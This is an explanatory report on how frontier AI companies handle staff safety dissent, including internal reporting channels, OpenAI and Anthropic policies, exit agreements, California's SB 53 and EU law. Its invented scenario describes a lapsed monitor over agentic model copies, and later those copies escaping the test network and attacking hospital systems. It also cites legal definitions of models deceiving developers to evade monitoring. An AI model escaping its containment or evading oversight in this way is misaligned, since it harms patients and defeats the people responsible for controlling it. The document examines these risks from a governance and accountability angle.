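# How AI companies handle safety dissent, project deadlines and reports to their leadership

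## Who decides at an AI company, and what is safety dissent?

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies are called frontier developers, a term that some laws define by the computing power a company uses and the revenue it earns. Before a release, staff test what the new model can do, what harm it could cause and how well its safeguards hold. Somebody then has to decide whether to release the model, change it, keep it for internal use or stop work on it. A company's internal governance is the set of rules, bodies and habits by which it makes these decisions, passes reports to its leadership and settles disagreements among its people.

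Safety dissent is an employee's stated disagreement with a company decision on the grounds that it could harm people outside the company. An engineer who objects that a model could help someone build a weapon is dissenting in this sense, but one who objects to a pay freeze, or who worries but keeps quiet, is not. A dissenter may be wrong, and people who share a worry may disagree about what to do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Some of them thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop, according to the summary in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Spokespeople for both companies replied that safety measures could slow their releases.

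### Who can decide, and who can stop

Titles vary, but most frontier developers have a research team, a safety team, an internal safety committee, a chief executive and a board.

The research team designs and trains the model. Its engineers and their leads decide daily questions, such as which training run to start and which fault to fix first. They can normally pause their own experiments, but they cannot hold back a release. The safety team looks for ways the model could do harm and builds safeguards against them. Some of this work is research and some is closer to enforcement. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described teams that write the rules for users, monitor models in use, act against abuse and pass what they learn to colleagues earlier in the development process. A safety team supplies evidence and advice, and the company's rules determine whether it can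 also block anything.

The internal safety committee is usually a group of senior staff from several departments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the powers of its committee, the Safety Advisory Group. The document is a safety framework, meaning a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. The group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for further tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and may do so without the group, whose members cannot "filibuster". The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death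 or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage; the company handles smaller harms by other means.

The board of directors oversees the chief executive. At OpenAI, the board may reverse a release decision or order a different course of action, and its Safety and Security Committee monitors safety more closely. Directors have wide powers but little direct knowledge, so they depend on management for much of what they know. For example, OpenAI's leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases.

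OpenAI has been changing these rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the framework was coming. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out a procedure in which the advisory group "may" review decisions, so it might not see all of them.

Unusually, most of Anthropic's directors are elected by a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which draws on the company's filing for its share sale. It would have to work through the directors it elects. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters. The board also has a safety and risk committee, which had two members in October 2026, according to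 The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which obliges its directors to weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. They may give up revenue for safety, but they decide the balance in each case.

### An invented warning

Suppose a frontier developer is testing how well a new model can hack. Copies of the model work as agents inside a closed network of practice machines, carrying out long tasks for days without a person directing each step. A monitoring program reads the log of everything each copy does and alerts a person if one tries to leave the network. An engineer notices that part of the network has produced no alerts for nine days. A software update changed the format of its logs, and the monitor has skipped them since. The test is still running, and the meeting to decide on the model's release is two weeks away.

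She has found that the monitor is off and that nobody knows what the model did during those nine days. A colleague can fix the monitor in an afternoon, but reading the logs would take people away from other work for a week or more.

She tells her team lead. The lead may respond at once by pausing the test, repairing the monitor and assigning two people to check the logs. Or the lead may know something she doesn't, for example that a second monitor watches every connection out of the network and has recorded nothing unusual. Telling her this could reasonably end the matter. The lead could also delay, repairing the monitor while the test continues and leaving the logs until after the release meeting. If she instead posted her warning only in a busy chat channel while the lead was on holiday, it might go unread.

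The lead then summarizes the project's progress and problems for those higher up in a weekly status report. The engineer wrote that nobody had watched the test for nine days, but the lead writes "monitoring gap on some test machines, now fixed". This is accurate but leaves out the unread logs. The lead may not be trying to hide anything, since the report has thirty other items and its reader has five minutes.

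The safety team prepares its paper on safeguards for the safety committee. Under OpenAI's framework, the paper should include any notable limitations of its information. A safety researcher could list the nine days there, but only after talking to the engineer, because the status report doesn't mention them. The committee might also decide that the gap has too little to do with severe harm to concern it.

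Suppose the committee does learn about the nine days, and its members recommend reading the logs first, which would mean a ten-day delay. The chief executive may agree, or may refuse because other tests found nothing alarming, and accept the remaining risk. If the chief executive refuses, the engineer has lost the argument, perhaps when she was right, but the person with authority to decide knew the facts. To her, this can look the same as being ignored unless somebody tells her what the committee read. OpenAI's framework lets employees ask for a summary of the test results and the committee's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the people who review a safety concern ask whether the right decision makers had sufficient information.

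The board is the last to hear about problems. Directors can demand any report they like, but if management writes "monitoring fully operational" in its briefing, they have no reason to ask about an earlier nine-day gap in monitoring.

### Dissent, report, outside disclosure and leak

The engineer can also speak in ways that skip some of these levels, and the differences matter for what may happen to her.

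If she argues at the release meeting that the logs should come first, she is disagreeing in the ordinary course of work, and nobody has to record her objection or reply to it in writing. OpenAI recommends raising most safety concerns this way because judging them takes a lot of context.

An employee makes a formal report through a dedicated company channel, such as a compliance office or a hotline. Somebody should then record it, look into it and tell her when the review is over, and she can later prove that she raised the matter. She may report anonymously, although in a small team the subject alone can give her away. Employees who keep their complaints inside the company can still end up in retaliation cases. AIWI, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers at AI companies, cites research in which internal whistleblowers made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower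 laws. That share does not show that internal reports are riskier than external ones, since most employees may complain internally first.

Outside disclosure means telling someone outside the company, such as a regulator, a member of Congress, the police or the public. It is not always a leak, because a former employee can publish an opinion without revealing anything confidential.

To leak is to pass confidential information to an outsider without the company's permission. If the engineer sends the logs to a journalist, her employer will call it a leak. One OpenAI policy lists media leaks as an example of misconduct but lets staff report to public authorities without telling the company. A court might see the disclosure to the journalist differently, because some laws protect disclosure to the press in narrow circumstances.

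A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish. Protection can depend on what the report concerns and who receives it, so even a careful formal report may lack it. A company's promise of protection is also different from a legal right. OpenAI presents its policy as protecting employees' rights to make protected disclosures, but AIWI argues that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly and the employment contract does not take those rights away.

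Retaliation is punishing an employee for raising a concern. Managers can dismiss people, demote them, take away their duties or leave them out of meetings. Suppose the company dismisses the engineer two months later for copying the logs to her own laptop, and she did copy them, against the rules. If managers would have dismissed anyone for this, they have not retaliated. If they normally ignore such copying and used it as an excuse to get rid of her for raising a concern, the copying is a pretext, meaning a stated reason that is not the real one, even though the accusation is true. To tell the two situations apart, an outsider would want to know how managers had treated other people who copied files, who decided to dismiss her, and what the decision-makers wrote to each other beforehand.

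### Why these disputes are hard to settle

The company holds nearly all of that evidence, along with the logs, the status reports and the committee's papers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging an internal culture that puts growth before safety. Few people outside the company could confirm or refute such a claim from firsthand knowledge.

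One way in is an independent review, an inquiry into a company's conduct by people outside its management. Its value depends on who picks the reviewers, what they may read, whom they may question and who controls publication. The same questions arise when outsiders examine models. ITPro quotes OpenAI as giving its outside assessors source code, training data and discussions with its researchers, according to what each evaluation needs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff some of the assessors speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

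Much risky conduct at AI companies is also not yet illegal. Running a test with a broken monitor may break no law, whereas whistleblower laws developed around matters such as fraud, unpaid wages and unsafe workplaces. In a June 2024 open letter, quoted in a mirrored copy of The Verge's report, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that existing protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were unregulated. Some newer laws, including California's, cover more.

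The signatories also said that confidentiality agreements kept them from giving particulars. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that few specific allegations came with the letter and offered those agreements as one possible explanation. Readers could not tell whether the signatories were withholding strong evidence or had little evidence.

Money can also influence whether employees speak up. They often hold equity (shares or rights to shares), which may become theirs only over several years. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, so a public warning could cut the value of what the dissenter and her colleagues own. An employee still waiting for her shares has a reason to keep quiet, while a researcher whom every rival wants to hire has less to lose by speaking.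 *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) puts the pay packages of the most sought-after researchers in the hundreds of millions of dollars and describes such people pushing OpenAI towards accepting regulation.

The employer has legitimate reasons for secrecy. A public account of the nine days would show attackers where the company's monitoring fails, and details of how a safeguard fails can help people break it. Training methods cost a great deal to develop, and a competitor who obtained them might use them less carefully. Logs can contain customers' data, and a complaint can name colleagues who did nothing wrong. Managers also need employees to follow decisions they disagree with, whether the decision is to release a model or hold it back. If any employee could stop a release by objecting, the company would release very little. An employee who once raised a concern may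 still do poor work, and her manager has to be able to tell her so. Safety work also depends on trust. Researchers can find faults only in systems they have access to, and managers who fear leaks will restrict access, leaving fewer people able to notice that a monitor has stopped working. OpenAI cited a "deep level of trust" when it dismissed three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

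An employee who gives a safety warning can lose her salary, her unvested shares, her standing in an industry with few employers and, if she is on a work visa, her right to stay in the country. She wants a real answer to her warning, and a record that she gave it in case something goes wrong and people ask who knew. She may also feel a duty to people outside the company, who cannot object to a test they have never heard of. She needs to know the rules in advance because she can lose her job over an honest mistake about what counts as confidential.

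## What do company policies promise to staff who raise concerns?

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and revised it on 12 January 2026. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had put its full whistleblowing policy online as of January 2026. In October, Diario TI's *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* (2026) still cited the January version.

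### OpenAI's policy, clause by clause

OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, agents and anyone else who provides services to the company. Contractors should first raise concerns with the firm that employs them, unless the matter involves OpenAI's own staff or is an emergency. The policy mentions former employees only in an appendix on the European Union, where the law also protects job applicants, suppliers and shareholders. Leaving former employees out of the main policy seems deliberate, because OpenAI listed current employees and contractors as the people it protects from retaliation when it answered the survey in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

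OpenAI sorts concerns into two kinds. Misconduct breaks the law or company policy, or endangers health and safety in the workplace. An "AI Safety Concern" is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. OpenAI's examples include gaps in testing before a launch, weak safeguards against known misuse and weaknesses in monitoring. The category can depend on intent. A deliberate breach of an AI safety policy is misconduct, but OpenAI lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. An employee who reports a skipped test may not know whether a colleague skipped it on purpose, and therefore which category applies.

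An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to her manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, a security team or the Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. After a check for conflicts of interest, an investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and takes the findings to the appropriate manager, who helps decide the outcome and any discipline. The employee should get an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, and should later hear as much about the outcome as privacy and the law allow.

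OpenAI prefers staff to raise a safety concern in ordinary discussion, but they can take it to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance reviews the concern with experts on the subject. The reviewers may conclude that the right people have made the decision, or are making it, and take no further action, or they may take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for this review, which it says is "not considered a formal investigation", and promises to communicate outcomes only "to the extent appropriate".

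The lighter procedure can be defended because informed people may disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, whereas an investigator can establish whether somebody leaked a file. The reviewers therefore ask who decided and what they knew, and they don't have to rule on who was right. The weakness is that the review may finish too late. The engineer who found nine days of unread logs has a safety concern, since a software update caused the gap and nobody broke a policy on purpose. Her release meeting is two weeks away, and Compliance could follow the policy exactly and still finish its review after the model is released.

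OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify anonymous reporters who use its Integrity Line, and investigators can send them questions without learning who they are. Whichever channel reporters use, the company shares their names and information only with people who need to know.

The ban on retaliation applies to both kinds of concern. It covers dismissal, demotion, loss of duties, harassment and subtler acts such as a pattern of isolating someone, and a manager who retaliates can be fired. OpenAI also protects people who help a colleague raise a concern, take part in an investigation or refuse to join in misconduct. People who report a concern need only a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention, so they can be wrong without losing protection. They lose it if they know their report is false or misleading. "Honest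 feedback or performance management" does not count as retaliation. An employer needs this kind of exception, but a manager could misuse it by presenting a punishment as a performance review.

Staff who raise a safety concern that involves no broken rule therefore get the same promise against punishment as those who report misconduct, but a weaker right to an answer. OpenAI lists retaliation as misconduct, so if her manager demoted her for the warning, her complaint about the demotion would get the investigation and the 30-day update that the warning did not. The law may also give her less support because, as *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out, ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law.

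AIWI has objected to other parts of the policy. In a preliminary evaluation, it found no clear separation between the people who handle reports and the company's lawyers, HR staff and executives. It also found that OpenAI did not rule out using attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential, to withhold an investigation's findings from an employee who later sues.

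### What the other companies have published

Anthropic has published part of its rules, and the others have published less. Most of what outsiders know about Google DeepMind and xAI comes from the companies' own answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. The table marks these entries "survey". The entries for Meta are based on the Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The survey answers and the findings on Meta date from November 2025, while Anthropic's entries also draw on the version of its safety framework in force since July 2026. Neither the Institute nor AIWI included Microsoft in its comparison, so the table marks it "not checked". Microsoft may or may not have a policy or publish it.

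| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | In part: breaches of its safety framework | Unpublished, apart from Google's code of conduct | Unpublished, apart from Meta's code of conduct | Not checked | Unpublished |
| Who is protected? | Staff; also former employees, contractors and research partners (survey) | Current and former employees, contractors and research partners (survey) | Employees, under the code | Not checked | Unpublished |
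| Does it cover safety concerns that break no rule? | Yes (survey), but not in the published part | Yes (survey) | Unpublished | Not checked | No, only breaches of law (survey) |
| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes | Yes (survey) | Yes, through an integrity line | Not checked | Yes, with no specified technical safeguards (survey) |
| Who receives reports? | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a director if the report is about that officer | Channels named in the code | Channels named in the code | Not checked | A manager, HR or Legal (survey) |
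| Deadlines | "Promptly" | 7 days to acknowledge, 30 for an update, 90 for an outcome (survey) | Unpublished | Not checked | None (survey) |
| Ban on retaliation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not checked | Yes, but with no list of forbidden acts (survey) |

The companies' survey answers warrant some caution. The Institute asked whether companies protect staff who go to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI answered "full" but added a note that mentioned only government agencies. Its January 2026 policy lists media leaks as misconduct and discusses protection for disclosure to the press only in the European appendix. Readers can compare OpenAI's answer with its policy, but nobody outside Google can check the deadlines that Google DeepMind reported in the same way.

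Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy was public, and pointed to Google's code of conduct, which tells employees where to take a concern and forbids retaliation. But Google said in the same answer that it has several internal policies on whistleblowing, and the Institute concluded that Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. Meta's code mentions a separate "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", which the Institute could not find online.

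Anthropic's published rules cover breaches of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Staff can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the framework. At least one executive who does not report to that officer can receive reports instead. The company promises to investigate promptly, record its findings and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If a report proves true and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly.

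This protects someone who can name a commitment the company has broken. An employee who thinks the commitments are too weak has to use another channel. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists a general forum for suggesting safety improvements and an emergency system for incidents of harmful use, but reserves the anonymous channel for possible breaches of the framework. If the engineer worked at Anthropic, she might still be able to use the anonymous channel. The company regularly publishes reports on its models' risks and its safeguards, and promises to act consistently with them or report noteworthy deviations. If a report had described the broken monitor as a safeguard, nine days without it could be a deviation.

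### The campaign to publish the policies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) launched a campaign in July 2025 at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill. More than 35 people and organisations signed, including former employees of AI companies, lawyers and academics. AIWI's launch text, *AI Companies*, called on companies to publish their complete policies on raising concerns, including whom they protect, what wrongdoing they cover, how reports are investigated and which outside bodies staff can approach. AIWI called this Level 1. Level 2 would add figures on how staff use the system and the outcomes of their reports.

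When the campaign began, AIWI rated OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, a French developer. Only OpenAI had reached Level 1, and no company had reached Level 2. OpenAI had published its policy nine months earlier, after a public row over its restrictive exit agreements.

Anthropic followed in December 2025 with its "RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy". AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls the policy partial because other rules, including those on ordinary breaches of law, stayed private. AIWI said Anthropic was the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is debatable, since California had enacted a law three months earlier that requires large frontier developers to run an internal reporting channel. By AIWI's count, four of the six companies had still not published their policies.

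OpenAI's revision came a month later. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* suggested that the revision could push other companies to do the same. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, answered Transformer's questions about publishing a policy.

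### What a good channel needs

Employees need to be able to report to someone who did not make the decision they are complaining about. They also need deadlines, an answer, a way to appeal it, and some public evidence that the system works. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) specifies an impartial recipient, ideally attached to the board; written acknowledgement within seven days; feedback within three months; an appeal to an independent body or board committee; and regular measurement of outcomes.

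None of the companies clearly provides an independent recipient for staff concerns. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI said that staff could report to a board member or committee, but its January 2026 policy lists neither as a channel. Under that policy, safety concerns go to Compliance, which decides whether to tell the board's committee. Transformer criticised an earlier arrangement in which reports went through the legal team that would also defend the company against the reporter. The January policy does not specify whom Compliance answers to.

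At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop and release models and also receives reports that the company has broken its own rules. An employee who objects to a release could be reporting to the person who approved it. Staff can choose to report to a second executive instead, which reduces this problem, though that executive may also have been involved in the decision. Anthropic has improved the rule for complaints about the officer's conduct. In December 2025 these went to the company's president, but under the July 2026 framework at least one recipient must be a board member.

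OpenAI's deadlines for handling misconduct reports are stricter than the Institute's. OpenAI sets no deadlines for safety concerns, even though an answer can be useless if it comes after a release, and Anthropic promises only to be prompt. Google DeepMind's reported deadlines are the best of the group on paper, and the company told the Institute that staff could go to regulators if it missed them. But the Institute gave Google DeepMind no credit for promising to acknowledge reports within seven days.

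The policies also promise little feedback to staff who raise concerns. OpenAI offers to tell them the outcome where appropriate. Anthropic's framework entitles the board to regular updates but does not mention any for the person who raised the concern. Someone who hears only that the review is over can't tell whether anyone examined the evidence.

The Institute found no formal appeal process at any of the eight companies it examined, and OpenAI did not add one in January. An employee who thinks Compliance misunderstood her can raise the concern again or go to a public authority. A second review by a director would be a modest step between the two. It would help most with safety concerns, where the first reviewers may defer to the people who made the decision.

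### Why companies want to hear it first

OpenAI says it encourages internal reports so that it can understand problems early and deal with them. This is reasonable, since colleagues already have the context needed to answer a safety question, whereas a regulator might need weeks to find the right person to ask.

Companies' other concern is trade secrets. In a statement published with its revised policy, OpenAI distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and cited national security as a reason to forbid revealing them except in legally protected disclosures. According to The Information, OpenAI and Anthropic have both lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Anthropic criticised the protections in an earlier California bill but openly supported the law that passed in 2025. According to Transformer, executives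 also worry about making their companies unmanageable.

These reasons explain why a company would want reports to stay internal, but not why it would hide the policy itself, which describes procedures and contains no model weights or training methods. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had given no public explanation for keeping their policies private.

Internal reporting also carries a risk for employees, because most recorded retaliation cases involve people who complained to their employer first. AIWI notes that the National Whistleblower Center, a US non-profit, therefore urges employees to be cautious about using internal channels. A company that wants to hear concerns first has to give its staff reason to believe they won't face retaliation.

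### Whether anyone uses the channel

A published policy alone cannot give staff reason to trust it. AIWI says that many employees don't know their company has a reporting system until it is too late. Others may know the policy well but doubt it after seeing what happens to colleagues. The three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 warned that their firings were having a chilling effect, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information and denies that it retaliated.

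Figures on how staff use the reporting channels would help. AIWI asks companies to track how many reports they receive, what share are anonymous, how often staff who report concerns suffer retaliation and how satisfied they are with the process. Anthropic has informally given some information on use to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, during a review of Anthropic's framework. The company has also committed to commissioning an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. Anthropic's board already receives quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, so the company could publish a count with little extra work.

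The number of reports would still need interpreting. A year without reports could mean that managers settled every problem in conversation, or that nobody trusted the hotline. If most reports in other years were anonymous, distrust would be the more likely explanation.

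## What do contracts and laws let an employee disclose?

If an employee's warning goes unanswered inside the company, two kinds of contract term can keep her from raising it elsewhere. A non-disclosure agreement forbids her to reveal confidential information, and technology companies routinely ask new staff to sign one. A non-disparagement clause forbids her to criticise the company, even with facts that are already public. Some laws override these terms, but only for certain people, subjects and recipients.

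### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement that banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. The journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement in Vox on 17 May, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

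The secrecy term kept the arrangement out of public view. The arrangement seems to have begun in 2017, according to AIWI, and by one estimate more than 500 people may have signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He said the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets put it at $1.7 million to $2 million. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from revealing its secrets.

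OpenAI changed course within a week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In the same post, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. But Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known of the provisions and approved them. His signature is on documents that gave the company broad power over employees' equity, which shows that he formally approved them but not that he read every clause.

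On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In a statement quoted by Quartz, the company also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing clauses, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee.

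Such a threat can work even if the company never carries it out. One former employee wrote in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that later legal advice suggested the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. But someone with most of her savings at stake would have had to risk losing them to test that in court.

In a July 2024 complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. They said the agreements required staff, among other things, to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to waive SEC rewards for useful tips. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. This problem was separate from the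 threat to equity, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. Five senators wrote to Altman about the complaint, and Senator Chuck Grassley later asked how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities. The SEC has not announced any action, and the allegations remain unproven.

### Contracts since 2024

Anthropic's standard severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms. When people began discussing the terms publicly in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June, about a week after OpenAI's reversal. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

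Outsiders know little about what the companies' contracts contain. AIWI reports the best comparison, a set of scores from the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic received 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that its non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google each received 7, while Meta and xAI received 0. A zero means that a company has published no such assurance, so its contracts could be better or worse than its score. Individual settlements may also contain terms that a company has dropped from its standard contracts.

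### California's SB 53

Employees' legal protections do not depend on a company's promises about its contracts, which it can withdraw. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to deal with it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains two ways the new law adds to these protections. The law creates new duties for frontier developers, and any employee can report a breach of them. It also lets some employees report grave dangers that don't involve a violation of the law.

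SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. Anthropic now passes the revenue test, with $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Companies rarely publish the computing power used to train a model, so outsiders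 may struggle to tell who meets the computing threshold.

The protection for reporting dangers that break no law applies only to a "covered employee". The statute's text on FindLaw, a legal information site, defines the term as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harmful theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a loss of control that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. LawAI points out that a court could read the definition broadly, to include everyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only part of the safety team.

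The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the company's work puts people's health or safety in "specific and substantial" danger, though she can turn out to be wrong. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

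A risk could meet one of these tests but not the other. If a model might destroy a billion dollars of property without endangering anyone, the risk would be catastrophic under the definition but might not threaten public health or safety. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2* records that lost equity value is not property damage for this purpose, so a fall in share prices doesn't count towards the billion dollars.

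According to FindLaw's text of the law's main section, a covered employee can report a problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. The company may not punish the employee for doing so or enforce a contract that prevents it. The section does not include journalists or campaign groups among the permitted recipients.

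Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Each month, the company must update anyone who has used it on the investigation and on what the company has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for answering a safety concern, so the law entitles some of its staff to regular updates that the policy doesn't guarantee.

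LawAI points out that an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly founded suspicion could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under this section if her manager punished her.

If the company dismisses an employee who reported a concern, she first has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. In section 1's example of an engineer who copied logs to her laptop, the company would need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her for breaking the rule even if she had never raised a concern, not just proof that she broke it.

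A court can issue an order before the case is over if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. It must consider the chilling effect on the employee's colleagues, and an appeal does not suspend its order. The company may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. The state can also fine the company, but only up to $10,000 per violation, which LawAI considers far too little to deter a large frontier developer. A lawsuit for damages might deter it more.

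Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors among the changes. This matters because companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous weaknesses. The word "illusion" is fair for contractors but too strong for employees, any of whom can report a breach of the company's published safety framework. The greater weakness may be that, as LawAI notes, the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken a law, so an employee could make a fully protected report that leads to no action.

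### Two warnings about the same model

Suppose the engineer who found nine days of unread test logs reads them. Her job is to keep the model inside its practice network, so she is probably a covered employee. She discovers that copies of the model got out without anyone directing them and began breaking into a hospital group's systems. Her managers still plan to release the model with the same safeguards. She tells the attorney general that another such attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 patients.

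SB 53 should protect this report because the report concerns a specific danger to health from an autonomous cyberattack and she has taken it to an authorised recipient. If experts later conclude that the hospitals' backup systems would have coped, she is still protected as long as her belief in the danger was reasonable.

Suppose instead that the model never left the network, but the tests show that a criminal could direct it to attack the same hospitals. Just as many patients could die. LawAI reads the definition of catastrophic risk as excluding human-directed cyberattacks of any size, so she could not report this as a catastrophic risk. If the company fired her for telling the attorney general, she would need to show that she had reported a violation of the law.

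She might be able to report this if she works for a large frontier developer whose published framework promised safeguards against this kind of misuse. Leaving those safeguards out could be a breach of SB 53. The nine-day gap in monitoring could be a breach for the same reason, even if the logs contained nothing alarming. Staff can therefore report more when their company makes precise public promises, so a cautious company has a reason to promise less.

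### Europe

European law protects more people than SB 53 does. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers contractors, former staff and relatives who might suffer because of a report, as well as employees. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has extended the directive to breaches of the Act.

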